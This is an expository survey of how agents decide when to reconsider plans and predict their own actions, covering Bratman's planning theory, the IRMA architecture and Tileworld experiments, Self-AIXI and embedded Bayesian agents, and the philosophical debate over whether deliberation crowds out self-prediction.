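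For partial plans to work, an agent's plans must be consistent with each other and with its beliefs, and the agent must work out the means in time to act. The plans must also be fairly stable. An agent that kept reconsidering whether to go to San Francisco would save no thought, and others would find it hard to plan to meet it at the airport.

A stable plan also lets an agent predict its own behaviour. Millgram, reviewing Bratman's 2018 book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, recounts Gilbert Harman's observation that a person who intends to do something also believes, roughly, that they will do it. This is why it sounds like a joke when someone feels secure about retirement because they plan to win the lottery. An agent with a firm plan can therefore value a first step on the assumption that the later steps will follow. That assumption is only as reliable as the agent's record of keeping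 such plans.

### The 1988 architecture

In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned this theory into a design for an artificial agent, later named IRMA (Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture). The agent stores its beliefs, its desires, the plans it has adopted, and a library of recipes for achieving results. It reasons in four steps.

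1. The *means-end reasoner* takes each unfinished plan and proposes ways to complete it. If the agent has decided to read a certain book today, the proposals might be to borrow it from the library or to buy it. A separate component proposes options that have nothing to do with existing plans, when the agent notices a new opportunity or threat.
2. The *compatibility filter* checks each option against the existing plans. Compatible options go on to deliberation.
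3. The *filter override* runs alongside the filter and looks for conditions that the designer has marked as important. If an incompatible option meets one of them, the agent considers it after all, together with the part of the plan that it conflicts with. Otherwise the agent drops the option without further thought.
4. *Deliberation* weighs the options that are left. The winner becomes a new intention and joins the agent's plans.

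The filter has to take much less computation than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate about everything. It could, for example, check only whether two actions overlap in time and place, which a computer can do quickly. A rough filter will let through some options that don't fit and block some that do.

Bratman and colleagues illustrate the design with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie has decided to fix a terminal's broken display by replacing the picture tube, and brings a new tube along. At the terminal it finds a spare tube of a slightly different kind. Using the spare is incompatible with Rosie's plan, and nothing triggers the override, so Rosie fits the tube it brought. If that tube is the better one, the filter has prevented a pointless comparison.

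But the spare may be slightly better, and Rosie may have had time to compare the two without delaying its other work. In that case the filter has made Rosie miss a better repair. Rosie does the same thing either way, and it could only find out which case it is in by comparing them.

The designer therefore has to judge the filter by its average results. Suppose a comparison takes three minutes, and on one visit in ten it turns up a spare that saves twenty minutes of later work. Comparing then saves an average of two minutes per visit, which is less than the three minutes it takes. Rosie should therefore ignore spare tubes as a rule, although it will lose a net seventeen minutes on one visit in ten. If good spares turned up on one visit in five, the average saving would be four minutes and Rosie should compare. The designer in effect estimates the value of computation once for a whole class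 of cases, so the robot doesn't have to estimate it in each case.

The override involves a similar trade-off. If Rosie finds that somebody has only turned the contrast off, it should reconsider replacing the tube, because turning a knob is far cheaper. An override that triggers whenever a cheaper repair seems possible will catch this case, but it will also trigger when the old tube turns out to be repairable. Weighing repair against replacement is complicated, and Rosie may spend more time on it than the better choice saves. Bratman and colleagues point out that a designer who reduces the risk of wasted deliberation increases the risk of missing a better option, and vice versa. An override that avoided both errors would let an option through only if deliberation was going to choose it, so the agent could skip the deliberation.

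### Experiments in Tileworld

How easily an agent should reconsider its plans depends on its surroundings. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes an artificial world built to measure this, in which a simulated robot moves on a grid with obstacles, tiles and holes. The robot earns points by pushing tiles into holes. Objects appear and disappear while it is thinking or moving, so a hole may be gone by the time the robot reaches it.

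Pollack and Ringuette could vary how fast the world changed, how much the holes differed in difficulty and reward, and how the robot reasoned. Cariani (2024), in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, sets out the reasoning rules. A simple robot went for the hole with the highest score. A more sophisticated one divided the score of a hole $h$ by a measure of the travel involved:

$$LV(h)=\frac{\text{score}(h)}{\text{dist}(a,h)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}2\,\text{dist}(h,t_i)}$$

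Here $a$ is the robot and $t_1,\dots,t_n$ are the tiles it needs. If a hole worth 12 points is four squares from the robot, and the two necessary tiles are one and three squares from the hole, the hole gets 12/(4 + 2 + 6) = 1. If a hole worth 20 points is ten squares from the robot, and both tiles are five squares from the hole, it gets only 20/30, or about 0.67. The simple robot would choose the second hole, and the sophisticated robot would choose the first.

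The override compared only points. The robot reconsidered if a new hole was worth at least a set number of points more than its current target, and Pollack and Ringuette could make the robot more or less committed by changing this number. However, the original world gave the robot very little to deliberate about, because filling holes was its only kind of goal and a hole's points did not depend on how the robot filled it.

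Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified world to compare agents that reconsider their plans at different intervals. *Bold* agents finished their current plan before reconsidering, *cautious* agents reconsidered at every clock tick, and a third type reconsidered after a fixed number of ticks. Bold agents did best when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time on reconsidering, and cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

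Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, also varied planning time, setting it to 0, 1, 2 or 4 time steps. Their agent moved around a 20-by-20 grid and scored by reaching holes, without having to push tiles. The rate of change ran from 1 to 80, and each setting had 25 trials of 15,000 steps. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better up to a rate of change of about 28, and the cautious agent did better above that.

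The bold agent sometimes won even when planning took no time, which is a little odd because replanning should then do no harm. One possible reason is that these agents always headed for the nearest hole, so a cautious agent may turn aside for a new hole that is slightly nearer and lose the one it had almost reached.

Slower planning hurt the cautious agent most. If a trip is ten steps long and each round of planning takes four time steps, a bold agent plans once and arrives after 4 + 10 = 14 time steps. A cautious agent plans again before every step and needs 10 × (4 + 1) = 50, so the hole is more likely to have disappeared before it arrives.

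Schut and Wooldridge also tested an adaptive agent that chose when to reconsider. It kept to its plan as long as

$$\text{distance to the target}<\frac{\text{average distance to a square}}{\text{estimated number of new holes}},$$

where the new holes are those that have appeared since it last deliberated. If the average distance is ten and about two holes have appeared, the agent continues towards a target four steps away but reconsiders one that is seven steps away. When planning was free, this agent beat both of the others at every rate of change. When planning took four steps, it scored about as well as the bold agent but moved around much less.

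The adaptive agent reconsidered sooner when planning was slower, although slower planning might seem a reason to wait longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain that the world can change more while the agent is planning. Their rule also includes no penalty for planning, so it gives the agent no reason to plan less when planning is slower.

Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* reports the most extensive of these experiments, which returned to the 1988 kind of filter in a richer Tileworld. The robot now had to refuel and build stockpiles as well as fill holes, and it scored more by matching the shapes of tiles and holes. Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination, for a total of 7,854 trials of 80,000 ticks each.

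The most committed robot seldom reconsidered before finishing a plan, and the least committed one stopped to weigh every change it noticed. The most committed robot had the higher average score at all 11 rates. The gap was statistically significant except in the slowest and fastest worlds, though it was not enormous. The *t* statistic, which measures a difference relative to the random variation between trials, was 1.1 at a rate of 1, rose to 7.0 at a rate of 20, and fell to 0.7 at a rate of 60. Beyond a certain point, extra commitment made no difference.

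Pollack explains this pattern by two opposing effects. In a slow world there are few new options to filter out and plenty of time to consider them. As the world speeds up, filtering saves more time, and that time matters more. But an agent in a very fast world completes few of its tasks, so each good opportunity it misses is a greater loss. In the fastest world, both robots failed at nearly all their tasks.

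Cautious agents did better in the fast-changing worlds of the earlier experiments but not in Pollack's. These results are compatible, because caution helped in Schut and Wooldridge's experiment when planning took no time, whereas Pollack's robots had to spend time reasoning. Pollack's committed robot could also override its filter for an important option, which a strictly bold agent can't do. All these experiments used a single agent on a grid, so they leave out coordination with others, which is half of Bratman's case for making plans. The rates of change at which one strategy overtakes another would be different in other environments.

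### The charge of plan worship

Even if commitment gives better results on average, it may seem irrational to stick to a plan after seeing that something else would be better. In moral philosophy, J. J. C. Smart made a similar objection to rule utilitarians, who held that people should not lie, because a policy of honesty has good results overall. He accused them of "rule worship". If good results are all that matter, and a person knows that a lie would do more good on this occasion, it is hard to see why they should follow the policy. An agent that values its plans only because they save thought seems open to the same criticism.

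Bratman's early reply concerns agents who don't stop to think. In one of his examples, a man has decided to go to the theatre and learns on the way that there is also a string quartet concert. If he thought it over, he might prefer the quartet. But thinking takes time, and he may have made other arrangements around the theatre, which he would have to check and perhaps undo. The improvement may not be worth the effort. He can't carefully work out each time whether it is without getting tangled up, so he relies on habits of noticing some changes and passing over others. Bratman holds that if these habits serve him well enough in the long run, it is reasonable for him to follow them and go to the theatre, even on an evening when reconsidering would have been better.

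This is a good answer for the man who walks on without thinking, because he has not yet seen that the theatre is the worse choice, but it does not help a man who has thought it through. He has already used the time to deliberate, and if the quartet still seems better after he allows for the trouble of changing his arrangements, the habit gives him no reason to go to the theatre.

Bratman limits the defence in this way to avoid rule worship. Edward McClennen suggested an unrestricted version, which would also support resolute choice, in which an agent carries out its earlier plan despite now preferring something else. Bratman rejects this version for reflective people but conjectures that it may suit the design of artificial planners. A designer can reasonably choose the program with the best overall results, much as in bounded optimality.

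Millgram describes a second reply that Bratman developed later. Planning is central to how people govern their own lives, and people care about governing their own lives. They therefore have a reason to follow through on their plans each time, in addition to the thinking that planning saves.

Millgram doubts that people care about self-government as much as the argument needs. Judging by romance novels, many long for uncontrollable passion, and many have children or rearrange their day by mobile phone from minute to minute. The explanation may also be too narrow. A battalion commander carrying out someone else's orders can plan just as incoherently as a person pursuing their own projects, and it would be strange if the two were irrational for different reasons. Even for someone who values self-government, it could only add some weight to the case for keeping a plan. That might settle a close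 choice between the theatre and the quartet, but it would hardly justify keeping a plan that had become much worse than the alternative.

### A cheap test for reconsidering

If the early defence depends on good habits of reconsideration, a designer needs to know which habits to build in. Cariani wants a rule for when to reconsider that works for any task and takes almost no computation, and finds that earlier rules fall short. Reconsidering at fixed intervals ignores what has changed. Comparing the points each option offers works in Tileworld, but not for a robot that needs only three more points to reach its target and has no use for a distant hole worth ten. The agent could compare how desirable the options are overall, but deliberation consists mostly of working that out.

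Cariani proposes that the agent compare options on single measures that it already knows or can estimate at almost no cost. In Tileworld these might be the points for a hole and its distance. The agent reconsiders if, on at least one such measure $i$,

$$d_i(\text{alternative})-d_i(\text{current})>\tau_i,$$

where $d_i$ is an option's score on that measure and $\tau_i$ is a threshold for it. The alternative must answer the same question as the present intention, such as which hole to fill next. Passing the test only reopens the question, and deliberation may still favour the old plan.

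Suppose a robot is heading for a hole that is worth 3 points and is eight steps away, and its thresholds are 3 points and five steps. A new hole worth 7 points triggers reconsideration because the 4-point difference exceeds the 3-point threshold. A new hole worth 4 points and six steps away does not trigger it.

The test can also miss a much better option if the improvement is spread over several measures. A hole worth 5 points that is four steps away gains 2 points and saves four steps. Neither difference exceeds its threshold, so the robot walks on, although the new hole would earn 1.25 points per step and the present one earns less than 0.4. Lower thresholds would catch this case but would also make the robot stop unnecessarily more often, the trade-off Bratman and colleagues described. Cariani doesn't test the rule and says simulations should compare it with its rivals.

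Some agents cannot list the measures behind their preferences. Cariani suggests that such an agent could build a rough model of what it values from evaluations it has already made, and use the model only to decide when to reconsider. This would be a self-model in the sense used here, and its mistakes would affect which options the agent notices. If the model left out distance, for example, the closeness of a new hole would never prompt the robot to reconsider.

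## The view that an agent can predict itself instead of planning

An agent with a firm plan can assume that it will carry out the later steps. In the third of the four views, the agent instead learns to predict its later steps from its own past actions, and these predictions replace most of the planning. The main example is Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues designed as an alternative to AIXI's exhaustive search.

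### AIXI, the ideal planner

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000. AIXI doesn't know what environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could generate. Each gets a weight, which is larger for shorter programs. If the shortest program for an environment has 10 bits, its weight is 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, and if it has 20 bits, about one in a million. After each observation, AIXI uses Bayes' rule to raise the weights of the environments that predicted it well and lower the others. The weighted average of their predictions is the *mixture environment*:

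$$\xi(o,r\mid h,a)=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h)\,\nu(o,r\mid h,a)$$

Here $\nu$ is a possible environment and $w(\nu\mid h)$ is its weight after history $h$. AIXI puts ξ in place of the true environment in the recursion for the optimal value, and takes the action with the highest resulting value. No computer could run it. Catt and colleagues also consider this kind of planning wasteful, because the agent discards its previous search and starts again after every observation.

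### How Self-AIXI chooses

Self-AIXI has the same mixture over environments, plus a second mixture over policies it might be following:

$$\zeta(a\mid h)=\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\pi(a\mid h)$$

The weight $\omega(\pi\mid h)$ is the probability the agent gives to policy π, so ζ is its self-model. To evaluate an action, the agent assumes that it will take the action now and afterwards behave as ζ predicts:

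$$Q(h,a)=\sum_{o,r}\xi(o,r\mid h,a)\Bigl[r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\zeta(a'\mid haor)\,Q(haor,a')\Bigr]$$

Self-AIXI then takes the action with the highest $Q$. It maximizes only over the present action and averages over all later ones. In the earlier example, option A gives a reward of 4, and option B gives 10 if the agent later chooses well and 0 otherwise. If the self-model assigns a 30% chance to choosing well, Self-AIXI values B at 3 and takes A.

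Self-AIXI searches one step ahead for the best action, but its horizon is longer because $Q$ includes all the rewards it expects later.

The advantage is that an average is easier to estimate than a maximum. In the earlier ten-step problem, finding the optimal value means working back through about 60 million histories. An agent with a self-model can instead simulate 1,000 futures for each action, acting in each as the self-model predicts, and average the results. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the standard error is at most 0.016, however long the futures are. This helps a practical program that imitates Self-AIXI, but Self-AIXI itself, like AIXI, is impossible to run if its mixtures include all programs.

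### Why the self-model improves

Self-AIXI treats each action it takes as evidence about its own policy. It multiplies each policy's weight by the probability that policy gave to the action, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1.

Suppose the agent regularly chooses between a button that gives a reward of 10 and one that gives nothing. Its self-model contains two policies with equal weights, one that always presses the better button and one that presses at random. The agent initially predicts that it will press the better button 75% of the time, but it presses that button every time because it looks for the best action at each step. Its prediction rises to 83% after one press and 94% after three. The agent therefore values a step that leads to this choice at 7.5 at first and 9.4 later. If the alternative to that step gives a certain reward of 9, the agent will first take the alternative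 and later switch to the step that leads to the buttons.

Self-AIXI chooses the action with the highest estimated value, which can't be lower than the average estimated value of the actions its self-model predicts. The self-model learns to predict these slightly better actions, which raises the agent's estimates of what it can achieve. If the class of policies is rich enough, the self-model can also learn that the agent keeps improving and predict its future improvements.

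### Search that trains its own replacement

Some of the strongest game-playing programs already use a version of this idea. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, has a neural network that suggests promising moves and a search that examines them further. The network is trained to predict the moves that the search selects. Better suggestions then help the next search find better moves, which the network learns to predict in turn. MuZero does the same using a model of the game that it has learned. Researchers call this transfer from search to network *distillation*, and Catt and colleagues regard it as a form of self-prediction, in which the program predicts its own improved choices.

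*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains how repeated short searches can add up to a long one. Suppose an agent searches five steps ahead and uses its self-model to estimate what happens after that. Once the self-model has learned to predict the results of these searches, a new five-step search in effect looks ten steps ahead. Once it has learned to predict the results of the new searches too, the next search in effect looks fifteen steps ahead. Self-AIXI is the extreme case, in which each search adds a single step.

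This explanation assumes that the self-model learns each stage accurately. A neural network may not, so results about Self-AIXI's exact Bayesian mixtures don't automatically carry over to AlphaZero.

### The convergence theorem

The main theorem of Catt and colleagues is that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[V^{*}_{\xi}(h_t)-V^{\pi_S}_{\xi}(h_t)\bigr]\to 0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

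Here $h_t$ is the history after $t$ steps, $\pi_S$ is Self-AIXI's policy, and the average is over the histories that Self-AIXI produces. Both values are expected values under the mixture ξ, so the theorem compares the two policies according to the agent's own beliefs about the environment. Catt and colleagues extend the theorem to the true environment by assuming that the mixture also becomes accurate about what would happen under AIXI's policy.

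The proof begins with the self-model. If Self-AIXI's actual policy is in the class and has some positive weight, the self-model's predictions converge to what the agent does. The best single action is then hardly better than what the self-model predicts. The last step is to show that an agent with nothing to gain from changing one action has little to gain from changing all of them. If the one-step gain is below β, the total shortfall is below

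$$\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma(1+\alpha)}.$$

If γ = 0.9, α = 0.05 and the one-step gain is below 0.01, the shortfall is below about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The number α comes from an assumption that Catt and colleagues call being *sensible off-policy*. It limits how much the agent's choice of action can widen the gap between the optimal value and the value that the self-model predicts. If the agent took the action that led to the largest gap, the gap would on average be at most 1 + α times the average gap after its usual actions. The assumption also requires 1 + α to be less than 1/γ, which is about 1.11 when γ = 0.9.

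The agent that values option B at 3 violates this condition. The gap is zero after A but 10 − 3 = 7 after B, and no multiple of zero is as large as 7. The agent would choose well after B, because it takes the best action at each step, but it expects to choose badly there, so it never picks B and never learns that its prediction was wrong.

Catt and colleagues conjectured that Self-AIXI satisfies the condition except in some exotic cases, but Meulemans and colleagues report that the condition fails for mixtures that weight all programs by length, as AIXI's does. The proof therefore doesn't cover the case closest to AIXI. They can drop the condition if the agent searches further ahead as time passes, but that brings back the planning that self-prediction was supposed to replace.

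Catt and colleagues also assumed that some suitable class of policies contains Self-AIXI's own policy, but they gave no example of such a class. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* provides one using reflective oracles, which are idealised devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracles.

### Random exploration as a repair

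*A Model-Free Universal AI* avoids the off-policy condition in its proof by making the agent sometimes act at random. An agent that underrates option B will then sometimes take it anyway, see itself choose well, and correct its self-model. The proof guarantees that if the agent's hypotheses include the truth, its shortfall from the true optimum eventually stays below any margin chosen in advance. AIXI cannot meet this standard for margins below a quarter, because it never acts at random and so can go forever without trying a better option.

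Exploration is dangerous in environments with traps. Suppose an agent acts at random on 1% of steps and one of its ten actions is fatal. It has a 0.1% chance of dying at each step and a less than 1% chance of surviving 5,000 steps. It would still count as near-optimal, because no policy could do better after the fatal action. Catt and colleagues chose a weaker standard partly for this reason, citing a proof that agents that meet the strictest standards of this kind are certain to die.

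The same paper describes AIQI, an agent that predicts itself without any model of its environment. For each action, AIQI predicts the total reward it will collect over a fixed number of steps. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, and sometimes acts at random. If it counts rewards over 20 steps, it has to wait 20 steps to see the total reward that followed an action, so it learns only from actions at least 20 steps old. Its predictions combine the behavior of the environment and the agent, and it never has to separate the two.

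### The experiments

Catt and colleagues also ran a small experiment with versions of AIXI and Self-AIXI that a computer can run. Both chose each action by simulating 500 possible futures. Each had to guess what it would do in parts of a simulation it had not yet explored. The AIXI version guessed at random, and the Self-AIXI version used a self-model learned from its own actions. The table gives their average reward per step over the last 2,000 of 10,000 steps.

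| Task | Random guesses | Learned self-model |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |

The self-model helped in the first three tasks and made no significant difference in the two easier ones. Catt and colleagues ran each task only once, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference was luck. The AIXI version can also reach optimal performance with more data and computation. Both programs searched before every action, so the experiment shows that a self-model can make search more efficient, but it did not test whether a self-model can replace search.

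### A faulty formula

Catt and colleagues originally gave a different formula for the value of an action:

$$\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h)\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h)\,Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)$$

Here $Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in environment $\nu$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. The mistake is in the weights $\omega(\pi\mid h)$, which depend only on the history before the action. If the agent takes $a$, it learns something about its policy, so its forecast of its later actions should change.

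Suppose a person is deciding whether to enrol on a course. Finishing it is worth 10, dropping out is worth 0, and not enrolling is worth 6. The person's self-model contains two equally likely policies. One enrols 90% of the time and always finishes, and the other enrols 10% of the time and never finishes. The original formula gives enrolling a value of 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is less than 6, so the person doesn't enrol. But someone who enrols is nine times as likely to be following the first policy as the second, so the chance of finishing after enrolling is 90%. The corrected formula uses this probability and gives enrolling a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the person enrols.

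The *Limit-Computable* paper points out the error and suggests that Catt and colleagues probably did not intend this definition, because it conflicts with the rest of their article. Under the original formula, Self-AIXI would follow *causal decision theory* at each step, which judges an action only by what it would bring about. Under the corrected formula, it follows *evidential decision theory*, which judges an action by what the agent should expect on learning that it had taken that action.

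The corrected formula may look too optimistic, since enrolling doesn't make anyone more disciplined. In this example, the optimism would last only until the person first dropped out. The diligent policy never drops out, so they would then know that they were following the other policy.

### Agents inside the world they predict

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not part of the game. Self-AIXI models the player as well as the game, but keeps its beliefs about the two separate. It uses its actions only to update its beliefs about its policy, and its observations only to update its beliefs about its environment.

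Meulemans and colleagues combine these beliefs. Their *embedded Bayesian agent* considers whole universes, each of which generates the agent's actions and its observations. It gives each universe a weight and updates the weights after each action as well as each observation. The agent's choices can therefore be evidence about the rest of the world. For example, a driver who decides to leave at dawn to avoid holiday traffic has some reason to expect other drivers to do the same.

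This is reasonable if other agents work in a similar way. Meulemans and colleagues mention two ways this can come about. The agents may have a common origin, like animals that share genes or AI systems built from the same model, or they may have arrived separately at the same solution to a problem. They measure the link between a policy π and an environment ν by

$$S=\log_2\frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)},$$

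which is zero if the agent considers the two unrelated. Suppose the agent gives probability 1/4 to the policy, 1/8 to the environment, and 1/8 to both together. Then $S$ is 2 bits. If this universe is the real one, the agent's total prediction error is at most 3 bits, compared with a limit of 5 bits for an agent with separate beliefs.

These are only upper limits, and an agent that expects similarities where there are none may learn more slowly. But an agent's predictions are never worse on average with joint beliefs than with separate ones, if the average is taken over all universes using the agent's own weights.

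### Cooperation between copies

The difference matters most in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 2 each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

Suppose an agent gives probability α to the other player being an exact copy of it. Otherwise, it expects the other player to cooperate with probability $c$. A copy will do whatever the agent does, so the expected payoffs are

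$$\text{cooperate: } 2\,[\alpha+(1-\alpha)c],\qquad \text{defect: } 1+2(1-\alpha)c.$$

The difference is 2α − 1, which doesn't depend on $c$, so the agent should cooperate if it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be a copy.

The agents can also discover that they are copies. In an example from Meulemans and colleagues, two identical agents play many rounds, and each cares only about the payoff of the current round. Say both start with α = 0.1, so both defect. They then keep making the same choice, which is evidence that they are copies, because strangers could choose differently. If a stranger had a 1 in 8 chance of defecting three times in a row and a 1 in 16 chance of defecting four times, the probability that they are copies would rise to 47% after three rounds and 64% after four. Both agents would cooperate from the fifth round on. But if they thought a stranger had at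 least a 1 in 9 chance of defecting forever, they would never have enough evidence to stop defecting.

The result therefore depends on the beliefs the agents start with. Meulemans and colleagues argue that α should be high because simpler universes deserve more weight, and describing two identical agents takes about half as much information as describing two different ones. This argument is strongest for exact copies. If two agents share only part of their design, describing them together saves less information, and they may differ in the part that decides whether to cooperate.

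### The causal objection

A causal decision theorist would still defect against an exact copy, because the players choose separately and neither choice affects the other. If the other player cooperates with probability $q$, cooperating yields an expected 2$q$ and defecting yields an expected 1 + 2$q$, so defecting is better by 1 whatever $q$ is. On this view, an agent that cooperates because its choice is evidence that its copy will cooperate has confused evidence with influence. Drinking more water than usual may be evidence of illness, for instance, but refusing a glass of water doesn't prevent illness.

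An evidential theorist can reply that thirst has already given the person this evidence, so drinking adds nothing to it. The copy is different, because the agent has no separate evidence of what the copy will choose until the agent has made its own choice. The evidential theorist can also say that two copies who reason causally get 1 each, while two who reason evidentially get 2. The causal theorist accepts these figures but thinks they show only that being a certain kind of agent is an advantage, since someone whose copy was going to cooperate anyway would still have got 3 by defecting.

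Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential approach partly because it allows this cooperation. That reason won't persuade anyone who thinks cooperating is a mistake. Their other, more practical reason is that current AI models predict what follows from what, and do not readily separate an action's effects from what the action indicates.

An agent can also cooperate for a mistaken causal reason. In another of their examples, an agent with separate beliefs thinks its environment may copy its actions, so it expects that cooperating will make the other player cooperate. With suitable starting beliefs, it ends up cooperating just as the embedded agent does. An observer could not tell from the two agents' actions which kind of reasoning either was using.

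An agent whose predictions all come true may still be wrong about the actions it never takes. For example, it might believe that any change in its behaviour would be disastrous, and so never test that belief. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in general environments, for any set of deterministic policies, the agents following them can hold beliefs that experience never contradicts and that make each agent's own policy look best to it. So mutual cooperation is only one of many patterns that such agents could settle into.

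### When the agent's own actions are too hard to predict

The convergence results for embedded agents also require that at least one universe the agent considers contains the agent itself. Wyeth and Hutter study what can go wrong when none does. Their *joint AIXI* treats its actions and observations as one sequence, predicts that sequence with a mixture over all programs, and plans by exhaustive search. But the search makes its actions harder to compute than anything in the mixture, so none of its hypotheses describes the agent. Since little else can be guaranteed about these actions, Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks them.

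In one very simple environment, the agent outputs a 0 or a 1 and receives the same digit as its reward. Ordinary AIXI's mixture learns this rule whatever the agent does. But for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never settle on the right reward. A hypothesis in the joint mixture gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts both the actions and the rewards, so a correct hypothesis about the environment can lose weight for predicting the actions badly.

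Rescaling joint AIXI's predictions solves the problem in this environment. Some programs in the mixture stop producing output, so the probabilities of the next digit being 0 or 1 can add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter show that if joint AIXI rescales them to add up to 1, it learns any environment that responds to its actions by a deterministic, computable rule. In the copying example, joint AIXI's persistent mistake was therefore to assign probability to the sequence ending, rather than to the wrong digit coming next.

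Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the repair extends to environments that involve chance, but have not ruled it out. They also don't know whether the original failure would occur in practice. No computer program can produce the sequence of actions that causes it, and joint AIXI, which picks its own actions, might never produce it either.

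## The view that an agent cannot predict the choice it is making

Self-AIXI assigns a probability to every action it might take, including the one it is choosing now. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi hold that an agent should not assign probabilities to its options while it is still choosing among them. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction.

### What the thesis covers

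Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, separates a weak thesis from a strong one. According to the weak thesis, an agent making a choice cannot be certain that it will or will not take a particular option. According to the strong thesis, the agent has no probability for any of its options, so a diner deciding between red and white wine can't even consider it 70% likely that they will order the red.

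Both apply only to the choice the agent is making now. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) defends a slightly adjusted version of each, but accepts that an agent can assign probabilities to its later choices, much as it would to another person's. Other people can predict the present choice. For example, a waiter who has served the diner for years may think the diner is 90% likely to order the red.

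### The betting argument

Decision theorists often measure a person's probabilities by the bets the person would accept. Someone who thinks 90 is a fair price for a ticket that pays 200 if it rains considers rain 45% likely.

This method fails when the agent bets on its own choice. Suppose option A is worth 10 and option B is worth 9, and someone offers the agent a bet that gains 2 if it does B and loses 3 if it does A. If the agent had no control over the outcome, it should accept only if it considered B at least 60% likely, because 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0. But the agent does control the outcome, so it has four options.

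| | Do A | Do B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the bet | 10 | 9 |
| Accept the bet | 7 | 11 |

The agent accepts the bet and does B, for a total of 11. It would do this even if it had been almost sure to do A before the offer, so its acceptance doesn't show how likely B was beforehand.

The odds don't affect the agent's choice either. If the bet gains 0.6 for B and loses 0.9 for A, the odds are the same, but accepting it and doing B is worth only 9.6, so the agent refuses and does A. Since it accepts one bet and refuses another at the same odds, it has no single betting rate for B, and Spohn concludes that it has no probability for B.

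Rabinowicz concludes instead that bets are a poor way to measure this probability. Hájek (2016) agrees in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, giving the example that he is confident of falling asleep tonight but would be much less confident if a million dollars depended on it. The bet changes the probability it is supposed to measure, but that doesn't mean there was no probability before the bet.

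Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that could measure an agent's probability for a present option. The agent agrees to a price for a ticket that pays 10 if it does B, without any idea whether it will have to buy the ticket or sell it. If it considers B 20% likely, the only acceptable price is 2. At a price of 3 it might have to buy, and at a price of 1 it might have to sell, with an expected loss of 1 in either case. The agreement gives it no reason to do B or to avoid it, because it doesn't know which side of the bet it will be on. Such complete ignorance is rare, as Rabinowicz admits, and the method assumes that the agent judges the agreement by its worst expected result. But the arrangement shows that a probability for a present option could be connected to betting.

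### Levi's argument from vacuity

Levi also uses bets, but to show that these probabilities would leave no role for the rules of rational choice. Suppose A is still worth 10 and B 9, and the agent can buy a ticket that pays 5 if it does A. It can buy the ticket and then do A, so it loses nothing at any price up to 5. The fair price is therefore 5, the full prize. If fair betting rates are probabilities, the agent must be certain that it will do A.

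According to the weak thesis, however, an option the agent is certain not to take is not an option. B is therefore not an option, which leaves only A. The same reasoning removes every inferior option from every choice, so a rule such as "choose the best option" would never exclude anything. Levi thinks such rules must sometimes exclude something, so he rejects the probabilities.

Rabinowicz objects that an agent may be willing to do two things together but not one of them alone. A driver behind a slow lorry may be willing to pull out and accelerate, but should not accelerate unless sure of pulling out. Similarly, an agent that is not sure it will do A should not pay 5 for a ticket that pays at most 5. Levi answers that the agent chooses the ticket and the action together, so this doubt cannot arise. If the agent considers the ticket alone, it treats A as something that may or may not happen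 and is no longer deliberating.

This answer works for a combined choice, but the ticket then shows only what the agent will do once it has chosen, not what it believed while deciding. Levi grants that the argument depends on equating betting rates with probabilities. He also concedes that an agent could coherently have probabilities for its present options, but says they would be useless.

Hájek objects that an agent can be certain it will choose the best option without yet knowing which one that is, a point that is especially important for bounded agents. Someone with two mortgage offers may be sure they will take the cheaper one but need an hour to work out which it is. During that hour, they could reasonably think they are 50% likely to choose each offer. Only an agent that saw the answer at once would be certain of its choice, and it would have no need to deliberate.

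### Whether the probabilities are useful

Spohn has a simpler argument that doesn't depend on bets. The expected utility of an option $A$ is

$$EU(A)=\sum_s P(s\mid A)\,u(A,s),$$

where $s$ is a possible state of the world and $u(A,s)$ is the utility of taking $A$ in that state. The formula contains the probability of each state given $A$, but not the probability of $A$ itself. The agent takes the option it likes most, "be its probability as it may", so Spohn sees no reason to include such probabilities in a theory of choice.

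The philosopher James Joyce, who rejects the thesis, agrees that reasoning "I will probably do A, so I should do A" is a fallacy. But the formula already prevents that inference, so Joyce sees no need to ban the probability of A as well.

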